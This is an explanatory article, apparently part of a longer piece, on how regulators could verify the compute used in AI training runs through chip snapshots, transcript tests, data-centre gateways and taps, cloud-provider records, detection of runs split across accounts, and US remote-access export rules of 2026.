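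Snapshots have to be taken at random moments because a developer who knew the schedule could load different weights just before each one. They can be rare, and Shavit's calculations assume an average of one per chip every ten days. The pauses still add up in a large cluster because the other chips may have to wait while one takes a snapshot. In the earlier example of 16,384 chips training a 400-billion-parameter model, some chip would pause about every 53 seconds. If each pause held up the whole run for half a second, training would slow by about 1%. With 100,000 chips, it would slow by about 6%. The developer would also have to store about 520 terabytes of copied weights over the 51 days of the 16,384-chip run.

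An inspector checks the chip's serial number, reads its log and looks for signs of tampering. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, but expects most such attacks to leave visible damage. Inspectors could visit the data centre, or the owner could send the servers to a neutral site after removing their storage.

Baker and colleagues worry more about the chips' own security. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' hardware protections, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

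### What the transcript adds

A genuine transcript contains the whole model and all the training data, so an inspector can use it to calculate the run's total compute from the formula C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The inspector doesn't have to find the other chips or add up their counters. A snapshot from any one of the 16,384 chips doesn't reveal the model's size by itself, but with the transcript it could be enough to calculate the total for the whole run up to that moment.

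The transcript also covers earlier training. Shavit would require every run to begin with random weights that a public program generates from a short starting number, so that the inspector can regenerate them. A developer who reported one long run as several short ones could not explain where the later runs' starting weights came from. This rule would be awkward for a company that fine-tunes another developer's model, since the company would presumably need that developer's transcript too.

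Small developers would have to keep transcripts as well, because without a transcript the inspector cannot tell whether the weights on a chip came from a student's project or a frontier run. Every owner whose chips might be inspected would therefore have to keep records of all its training.

Unlike a licence, this scheme doesn't stop a run. The inspector may discover a violation only after the model is finished, when copies may already be elsewhere. Shavit intends the scheme for developers who would break a rule only if they expected to get away with it. Inspectors who want to catch a run before it reaches the limit can look for smaller runs and inspect chips continuously.

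### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip, only enough to find at least one from each large run. Shavit calculates the number as

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × (Tₘ / T)

where

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | Chips inspected in each monitoring period |
| p | Desired probability of catching the run |
| q | Probability that inspecting one random chip reveals the run |
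| H | Size of the run in FLOP |
| a | Operations one chip can perform in a day |
| T | Length of the run in days |
| C | Number of chips the owner has |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day |
| Tₘ | Length of a monitoring period in days |

A run of H operations lasting T days needs at least H / (a × T) chips. Dividing this by C gives the share of the owner's chips that took part. The bracket in the second line is the probability that a chip saved at least one snapshot during a monitoring period. An inspector who examines n random chips misses the run with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for n gives the fraction in the first line. The factor Tₘ / T spreads these inspections over all the monitoring periods in the run.

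Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and the inspector wants a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days of its end. Shavit assumes each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day. His figures correspond to a year-long run.

- The run needs 1.27 × 10²⁶ / (8.64 × 10¹⁹ × 365), or about 4,030 chips. That is 4.03% of the owner's chips.
- With one snapshot every ten days on average, the probability that a chip saves at least one in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%.
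- One random inspection therefore reveals the run with a probability of about 3.8%.
- To reach 90%, the inspector needs slightly more than 59 inspections over the year, which rounds up to 60, or about five a month.

A training run of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the amount used for DeepMind's 2022 language model Chinchilla, needs only 19 chips for a year. About 1 in 5,500 of the owner's chips would take part, so the inspector would need about 13,300 inspections. Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more of the chips the inspector samples from.

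The table gives Shavit's figures for other sizes. A dash means the owner has too few chips to finish the run in a year.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10²³ | 19 | 132 | 13,300 | 1,330,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
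| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

When a run uses only a small share of the chips, the number of inspections is roughly proportional to a × C / H. If chips become three times as fast, the run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs a third as many of them, and the inspections rise from 60 to about 180. If chips stay at their original speed but there are a hundred times as many, the inspections rise from 60 to about 6,000. Enforcing a fixed threshold therefore takes more inspections as the industry grows. The number needed to catch the very largest runs can stay about the same, as long as those runs grow at the same rate as the stock of chips.

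Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor chips worldwide. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. By the same formula, catching a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 23 inspectors.

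Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023, so the stock has probably passed ten million already.

### What the formula assumes

The formula is conservative because it assumes that every chip always runs at peak speed. If the chips ran at 40% of peak, as in this article's earlier examples, the run in the worked example would need two and a half times as many chips, and about 23 inspections would be enough.

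A training transcript covers only the training that came before the snapshot, so a snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit is not evidence of a violation. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach at least twice the limit. With 100,000 chips, catching a run of twice the Californian threshold would take about 76 inspections a year. Catching a run 10% over the threshold would take about 760, because only snapshots from its last 10²⁵ operations would show a violation. Shavit argues that missing a run of less than twice the limit may matter little, because models improve slowly with additional computation.

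Changing the number of chips does little to help a developer avoid detection. Using fewer chips for longer makes each inspection less likely to find one of them, but there are more inspections before the run ends. Shavit calculates that this reduces the probability of detection by less than 5%, even for a run that takes 100 times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

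Sharing a run among several owners is a better way to avoid detection if inspectors examine only one of them. Shavit proposes treating all the owners as a single owner, but inspectors then have to sample from a much larger stock.

The calculation also depends on a complete register of chips. Shavit expected one to be feasible because, in 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips. Monitors could count the chips as they left the factory and record each change of owner. By then, however, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Inspectors therefore cannot expect to catch runs small enough to be done on these chips and consumer graphics cards.

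### Chips that do other work

The firmware has to detect when to take a snapshot and identify which part of memory contains the weights. Shavit suggests the firmware could record the program along with the memory, so that the inspector can check later where the program stored the weights. More intrusively, a trusted server could approve every program before the chip runs it.

Neither method helps if the chip is doing work that the rules don't cover. Shavit admits that firmware cannot easily distinguish such work from training. Until it can, he concludes, some chips must be exempt from the logging firmware. The scheme would then show only that no violation took place on the chips that the owner allowed inspectors to monitor.

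Exempting even a small share of chips could be enough for a large run. At the speed used earlier, an owner of 100,000 chips who exempted 8% of them could complete a run at the Californian threshold within a year without producing any snapshots. Exempting 0.8% would be enough for a run at the European threshold.

Inspectors could now use the telemetry classifiers described earlier to question some claims for exemption, though disguised training might still escape them. Shavit suggests instead that every chip occasionally save copies of its memory and programs, whatever it is doing, and that inspectors sort the copies afterwards. To do that, inspectors would have to check what program a chip ran and where it kept the model and data, when the developer may have tried to obscure both. Baker and colleagues still listed this as an open problem in 2025.

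### Testing whether a transcript is genuine

The inspector could test a transcript by repeating the whole run, but that would take as much computation as the original training. Even a faithful repetition would not give exactly the same weights, because small rounding differences between chips build up. Shavit therefore built on an existing method called proof of learning. The inspector picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats only the training between them and checks that the result is close to the second checkpoint.

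If a developer hid extra training data in a tenth of these segments, an inspector who repeated 22 segments chosen at random would have a 90% chance of including at least one with the extra data. For a run with 1,000 segments, that would take about 2% of the original computation. Extra data in only a few segments would be much harder to find this way.

When Shavit published his proposal, other researchers had already shown how to fool the original version of proof of learning. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed additional tests. One of them relies on the fact that a model remembers recent training examples slightly better than older ones. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define

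memorisation = (average error of W on data not used in training) − (error of W on d)

In a genuine training transcript, the model's memorisation of a batch of data is usually highest at the first checkpoint after it trains on that batch. A checkpoint that the developer invented, or made from other data, doesn't show this pattern. The inspector can test for the pattern on 1% of the data.

Another test prevents a developer from choosing convenient data after training. The developer computes a hash of the entire dataset, and a public program uses the hash to generate both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data would produce a different order, which would not match the checkpoints. The new tests add about 1.3% to the computation of the original run, not counting any segments that the inspector repeats.

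The tests caught all the published kinds of forgery that Choi and colleagues tried. Hidden additional data matters most for a compute threshold, because it also hides computation. The memorisation test cannot detect it, because the inspector doesn't have the hidden data. But when Choi and colleagues added 50% more data of the same kind to one segment, or 5% of a different kind, the weights changed noticeably more than usual. Repeating the segment then exposed the difference. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments could still escape detection.

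Their main experiments used GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. Training took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or one fifteen-millionth of the Californian threshold. They also examined published checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters. The memorisation pattern was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but it appeared weaker near the end of training.

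The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because it requires the developer to fix the data before training starts. Shavit had already identified this problem. An inspector might therefore be able to confirm a model's pre-training but not its reinforcement learning.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed better tests for forged data and code as an open problem. They expect that this kind of technical verification can be evaded until researchers make substantial progress.

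Secrecy is also a problem because a transcript contains everything a competitor would want to steal. Shavit proposes that the developer first give the inspector only hashes of the transcript. Later, the developer loads the real files into a trusted cluster, a small group of chips with no outside connections. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, runs the tests and reports only whether the transcript passed. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector supply and secure the chips while the developer controls everything that leaves the building. They list building such clusters as work still to be done.

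### Fingerprints of a data centre's traffic

Inspectors could also collect hashes outside the chips, which would avoid relying on the chips' firmware. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a research paper from Oxford that first appeared in April 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a gateway on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway would hash everything that enters or leaves and send the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data.

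The verifier can later select some of the hashes and require the operator to deliver the matching data to a secure facility. There, the operator's declared work is repeated to see whether it produces the recorded outputs. As with Shavit's inspections, a random sample is enough. If the operator misreported a fraction m of the records, the verifier will find at least one false record in k checks with probability 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported 0.1% of the records.

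Inspectors can learn little from these records about the size of a training run. Gradients normally travel between chips inside the data centre and never reach the gateway, which doesn't measure how much computing the chips do. Cankaya and colleagues aim instead to stop an operator from getting the results of undeclared work out of the building. A developer could still train a secret model but would struggle to move it elsewhere or sell its answers.

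The records would be more informative about a run spread over several sites. In the earlier DiLoCo example, each copy of a 70-billion-parameter model sends about 280 gigabytes every 83 minutes. If the copies are in different data centres, this data has to pass through the gateways. The operator would have to explain the traffic if the verifier asked, and the explanation should reveal that the sites are training one model.

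The design's main advantage is that the two sides don't have to trust the same processor. Passive optical splitters divide the light in a fibre so each side receives a copy of the signal. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has altered them. The gateway also replaces parts of each message, such as certain identification numbers, that an operator could use to hide information. The two sides generate the replacements together. Each commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines them, so neither side can control the result.

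Some information could still get out, because tiny calculation differences when the verifier repeats a model's work leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. Cankaya and colleagues consider the worst case, in which 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second and the operator controls all the outputs. The operator could then leak 40 million bits a second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact repetition would close this gap, and it is already possible for inference when the hardware, software and batch size are the same. In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software designed to make a large model's results exactly repeatable.

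The operator would have to store everything the hashes cover, including customers' requests and the model's answers, for as long as the agreement required. Each token in a streamed answer comes with about 200 bytes of packaging, which in the worst case above amounts to about 6,900 terabytes a day before compression. Cankaya and colleagues still expect storage to be a negligible part of a data centre's costs.

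Nobody has built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues' simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at that higher speed. A demonstration would take a small team of engineers a few months. A working system would also need guards or cameras to ensure that the data centre had no other connections, a problem Cankaya and colleagues leave to others.

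### Taps inside the cluster

A tap between servers or chips would reveal much more about training than a gateway at the edge. Baker and colleagues describe devices that record a random sample of the data passing between parts of a cluster. The verifier compares the sample with the traffic that the declared work should produce. Gradients in the sample would be strong evidence of training. Taps throughout the cluster could show which servers exchanged gradients and, with enough coverage, which chips belonged to the same run.

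The most revealing taps, which would record all the traffic between chips, are the hardest to install because engineers would have to redesign networking hardware that is often proprietary or built into the same package as the chip. Taps farther away are easier to add but miss the traffic inside each server. As with power sensors, full coverage might take millions of devices. Researchers have yet to develop a reliable way to confirm from tap data that a cluster did only the declared work.

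Taps can read the traffic only if it is unencrypted or the operator shares the key, so they conflict with the encrypted clusters described earlier unless the design provides for both. A tap would have access to parts of the operator's model and data, so Baker and colleagues want the same joint vetting as for power sensors, in which both sides agree on a simple, open design, scan the finished devices and take apart a random sample. The verifier also needs enclosures that show whether the operator has opened them.

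Network taps and external sensors are two of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues recommend combining, because each layer has weaknesses.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of programs, models and data | Flaws in the hardware are hard to repair |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
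| External sensors | Power use and other physical signals, combined with repeating samples of declared work | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | A small, loyal team may keep a secret |
| Interviews | Admissions and inconsistent answers | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

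Each layer has to cover hidden data centres as well as the undeclared use of known ones, since a developer would look for the least risky gap. Inspectors cannot use taps and transcripts to find chips they don't know about. For the technical layers, Baker and colleagues would fill this gap by tracing chips from the factory to their destruction, or by building servers that block work the agreement forbids.

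Employees may know about secret sites, and they can also supply information that chips lack, such as which jobs belonged to the same model. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. It would be difficult to keep a frontier run secret with that many people involved. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new hardware, so governments could introduce them before the technical layers were ready. But Baker and colleagues warn that fewer people will be able to report violations as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

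## Cloud providers that add up a customer's computing

Inspectors who read weight snapshots depend on the developer's records of its training. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has records too. The provider knows several things a chip cannot measure: who the customer is, how many chips it rented, how they were connected, how long it kept them and what it paid.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. Providers would keep records of their largest customers and check those records against what the customers report. They could also refuse to supply chips for a large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government.

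### What providers already record

The table follows Heim and colleagues' summary of what providers collect, which draws partly on six interviews with providers in 2023 and 2024.

| Records about | Examples | Do providers collect them? | Can the customer falsify them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| The bill | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
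| The cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Only by changing the workload, probably losing speed |
| Each server | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Only by changing the workload, probably losing speed |
| The workload | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

Billing records are the hardest for a customer to falsify because the provider assigns the chips itself. A customer can sign up under another company's name, but it cannot use 10,000 chips while paying for 1,000. Providers avoid looking at customers' code and data, and their terms of service usually allow them to look only to keep the cluster working or when the law requires it.

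Inside its own data centres, a provider can largely establish the third of the four facts, which other chips are part of the run. It knows which servers it assigned to a job and which servers can communicate over the network. It also measures how much data enters and leaves the cluster, which can indicate whether machines elsewhere took part.

Providers are less certain about what kind of work a customer is running. Heim and colleagues suggest starting with the hardware a customer requests, since few customers other than developers of large models need tens of thousands of chips on a fast network. The provider would then ask what the chips are for, compare the answer with its measurements and investigate doubtful cases. They warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when an alarm leads to a report to a regulator.

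### From chip-hours to a ceiling on FLOP

A provider can calculate the most that a customer could have computed from the bill alone:

customer's total ≤ number of chips × peak speed × seconds rented

The provider can turn this ceiling into an estimate by multiplying it by the fraction of peak speed that such chips usually reach. It can then replace the assumed fraction with measurements from the servers. The table shows the results for a customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 100 days.

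| What the provider uses | Customer's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The bill and the chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| The bill and the peak speed with 16-bit numbers | 8.5 × 10²⁵ |
| The second row, assuming the chips reach 40% of peak | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| The third row, with measurements showing the chips idle for 40 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Only the first row is true regardless of what the customer runs. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the laws count both kinds of operation equally. From the bill alone, the provider therefore cannot rule out a run above the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it could if it knew the customer had used only 16-bit numbers. For customers with fewer than about 1,600 H100s, the bill is enough to rule out reaching 10²⁶ FLOP within a year.

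Small differences in the assumptions change the answer considerably. Heim and colleagues say a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second per H100, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time at that utilisation, and 38,000 would be enough for 10²⁶.

Even a perfectly measured total gives only an upper limit on the computing used for any one model, as with signed counts from the chips. The provider has more information, though, because it can separate jobs that ran on different servers. It can also do the calculation today, without new hardware.

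### Runs divided among accounts

A developer could keep its total at each provider low by splitting a run among several accounts or companies. This is called compute structuring, after the practice of breaking a large bank transaction into small ones to avoid a reporting limit. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) considers two ways of dividing the work. The accounts can work in sequence, with each training the model for a while and passing the partly trained weights to the next. They can also work in parallel, with each training its own copy on different data and the copies exchanging updates.

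They argue that cloud providers could detect both, given five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training.
2. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and transfers to and from the internet.
3. They can verify who their customers are.
4. They report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
5. A developer wants to finish its model within about 18 months. If detection forces the developer to take three years or more, Seferis and Fist count that as success, because the rest of the field will have moved on.

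Heim and colleagues' findings support the second assumption. The fourth is mostly a proposal. Seferis and Fist expect the difficulty to be political, because governments would have to agree on a common system.

Each provider first classifies the jobs it runs. If the customer says a job is training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise it compares the job with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between servers. A job above all three counts as training, a job above one or two as "potentially training", and a job below all three as something else.

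The limits are low so that the parts of a divided run will exceed them. To enforce a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on the total, which 1,000 chips would reach in 29 days at the earlier rate of 400 trillion operations a second each. They would set the speed limit low enough that a developer who stayed below it would need three to four years to train a frontier model. For 10²⁶ FLOP in three years, the limit would be about 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 2,600 chips.

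A second procedure then examines all the jobs of one customer that might be training:

1. It takes every period between the start of the customer's first job and the end of the last.
2. It adds up jobs that ran one after another. If their total exceeds the legal threshold, or their average speed exceeds the speed limit, it marks the customer for inspection.
3. It does the same for jobs that ran at the same time, provided that they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
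4. It repeats the test with both kinds of job added together.

Splitting a run into consecutive jobs changes neither the total computation nor the speed, so the second step should detect it. Copies trained in parallel normally must exchange a lot of data, which the third step is meant to detect. Seferis and Fist also argue that disguising a job does not help, because a developer can add false activity but cannot remove the operations, speed or bandwidth that training needs.

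This last argument works because the sorting is a test of size. A company that uses 3,000 chips to answer customers' questions also exceeds the speed limit, so its work counts as potentially training. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms, arguing that only a few companies can afford frontier training, so extra inspections would cost little. But the limits also apply to much smaller customers, including anyone who uses 1,000 chips for a month.

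The first assumption has a similar weakness. Perhaps fewer than ten providers can host a whole frontier run, but many more could probably host a hundredth of one. If the central body receives reports only from the largest providers, its total will omit any parts of a run placed with smaller ones.

For jobs running in parallel, the result depends on the limit for exchanged data. Seferis and Fist would set this limit by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of updates, then lowering the product by a few orders of magnitude to be safe. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes, and one update every ten seconds for 100 days makes 864,000 updates, so the product is about 690,000 terabytes. Dividing that by 1,000 gives a limit of about 690 terabytes.

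Copies that exchanged results every 500 steps, as in the DiLoCo experiments described earlier, would each send at least 1,400 terabytes and trigger an inspection. If they exchanged results only about every three days, they would send about 25 terabytes and would not trigger one.

Seferis and Fist name training with almost no communication as the one case their method cannot handle. They doubt that such training would work for frontier models, partly because the experiments they cite involved models with at most a billion parameters. INTELLECT-1, which had ten billion, was still far below the frontier.

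They did not test either procedure on real or simulated records, so nobody knows how many customers would face inspection. Both procedures also depend on every provider sorting its own jobs correctly. The second adds up only the jobs that the first has passed on, so a provider that was careless or wanted to protect a valuable customer could leave part of a run out of the total.

### Three providers and one run

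Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and divides the work equally among three providers. Each sees 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is four times the European threshold but only 40% of the Californian one. The work would take about 11,600 chips at each provider for 100 days if all three ran at the same time, or about 34,700 chips for 33 days at each provider in turn.

Each provider could tell that the customer deserved attention, because even the smaller group of chips is more than four times over Seferis and Fist's speed limit. But if the developer replied that it was training a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider's records would be consistent with that. A rule requiring providers to report only jobs above 10²⁶ FLOP would produce no reports. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate speed as well as totals, and to report in a standard form so that others can combine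 the reports.

To find the full total, the providers, or a central body on their behalf, would have to combine four kinds of record:

| Shared record | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The customer's verified identity | Shows that the three accounts belong to one developer |
| The operations and dates of each job | Gives a combined total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Whether each job may be training | Shows which operations could count toward a model |
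| The size, time and destination of data transfers | Suggests whether the jobs trained the same model |

All three providers have to take part, because any two of them account for only 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total also falls to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP if one provider mistakes its share of the training for inference. If the developer rented the chips through three different companies, the providers would also have to trace those companies to the same owner.

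The first three records show the most computing the customer could have put into one model at these providers. They would look the same if the customer had trained three separate models with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, all below the Californian threshold.

The transfers help distinguish these cases. A checkpoint for a 400-billion-parameter model, including the data needed to resume training, is about 6.4 terabytes. If a file of that size left the first provider as its job ended and reached the second just before the next job began, the two jobs probably trained the same model. In a parallel run, similar transfers would recur throughout. The providers would still need the developer's explanation, or an inspection of the checkpoints, to be sure. They would also miss any earlier training on other computers.

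### The American proposal of 2024

The United States first tried to involve cloud providers through Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. According to Heim and colleagues, the order called for American providers to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used their services to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. In early 2024 the department proposed rules to put this into effect. The rules would have required providers and their foreign resellers to run a Customer Identification Program, checking the identity of every foreign customer and its ultimate owners.

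An advisory committee on telecommunications security objected that checking all foreign customers would do little against cyberattacks, threaten privacy and make American providers less competitive. Heim and colleagues were concerned instead that the rules left out American customers. The order also didn't say how anyone would verify the reports that American developers themselves had to make.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also set a threshold based on training size. It controlled exports of the weights of unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, counting any later fine-tuning toward the total, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains. The Commerce Department announced a few months later that it would not enforce the rule.

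### The remote-access rule of November 2026

American export controls still prevented Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but it was unclear whether the companies could rent those chips in other countries. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside the export rules. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the bureau's authority to remote use of controlled chips, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill has not become law.

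The conditions the department set that month for selling H200-class chips to China also require recipients there to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

BIS then acted without the new law. On 16 November 2026 it announced an interim rule on remote access, which took effect three days later, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre gives restricted companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. Restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau, China, Russia, Iran or 19 other countries under American arms embargoes.

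The limit is 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance", the sum of all the chips' performance scores under the formula described earlier for the A100. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s exceed it.

The limit therefore applies to how fast a company can compute, no matter how long it rents the chips. None of the law firms' accounts of the rule mentions a test based on the operations used to train a model. A company that rented 758 H100s for a single day would exceed the limit, even if it trained nothing. At the earlier rate, 757 H100s, the most a company could rent without exceeding the limit, would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, just below the European threshold, and would take more than ten years to reach the Californian one.

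The purpose of the work does matter in two cases. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for restricted companies, so a data centre may need to know whom its customers' models are for. The rule also makes an exception for computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers. In both cases, a provider will probably have to rely largely on what the customer says, because its own records do not show who will use a model.

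Most of the required checks concern ownership:

- Before shipping, the supplier must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt.
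- The supplier must keep records of these checks. It must also warn buyers that they will need permission if they later start serving restricted companies above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- A data centre that already provides "significant" computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue.
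- Suppliers that rely on the exception for recommendation systems must report the arrangement. Those that ship to American-owned recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil must report every month on the equipment.

According to the law firms, these duties do not include reporting a customer's training runs or its total FLOP. They could still make compute structuring easier to detect, because tracing accounts to their owners is the first step in adding up usage across accounts. The ownership checks also help show who rents a provider's chips, which Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence cannot report, although it can report where the chips are.

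The rule also adds up computing power across data centres, but only if they share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". A restricted company could apparently rent 757 H100s from each of two unconnected providers without reaching the limit at either. If it trained one model across both, the bureau might argue that the data centres were linked. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the limit as applying to one data centre or a linked group.

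Courts may not uphold the whole rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of it, since BIS had supported a new law to gain such powers. BIS also now says that a 2023 control already applied when a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. According to National Law Review, this is likely to surprise companies that thought their rental contracts were legal.

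### Developers with their own data centres and providers abroad

A cloud provider can report independently on a developer's computing only if the two are different companies. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, and other leading developers have close partnerships with the companies that supply their chips. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing that a company provides to itself, so that the company could not escape them by claiming to have no customers. This would ensure that records exist, but the company being checked would keep them, so a regulator would also need audits, or evidence from the chips, power supply or network.

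A developer can also go abroad. Heim and colleagues expect training to move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt similar rules. Under the November rule, the United States can regulate some foreign providers because they use American chips, but the rule covers only customers linked to restricted countries. It does not cover rented chips inside the United States, according to National Law Review. An American developer that divided a training run between providers in Virginia and Norway would face no new check on its total computing.

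### Privacy and customers with several accounts

Combining records would give providers or a regulator a detailed picture of a customer's business. A rival could learn from chip-hours alone that a company had begun a large training run. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That protects most customers, but in the example of three providers, those grounds might appear only after the providers combined their records.

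Seferis and Fist propose replacing customers' names with identifiers. Each customer would need the same identifier at every provider, so somebody would have to assign the identifiers and keep the list of names. A central body could do this without showing one provider another's records. Heim and colleagues also hope customers will eventually use protected areas of the chip to prove facts about a job, such as the amount of computation, without revealing code or data. In 2024 they considered these techniques unproven in commercial use.

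Many customers have several accounts for ordinary reasons. A company may separate research from its public service, use a second provider in case the first fails, or acquire a business that already has its own contracts. Adding up these accounts could produce a total above the threshold even if no single model comes near it. A reseller may instead have one account for hundreds of unrelated customers, which its provider would see as a single very large customer.

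Heim and colleagues would let customers explain such totals by showing, for example, that they had trained several smaller models. The provider would check the explanation against its own records and refer inconsistencies to the regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky customers and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. They compare the regulator's requests for further checks to selective tax audits.
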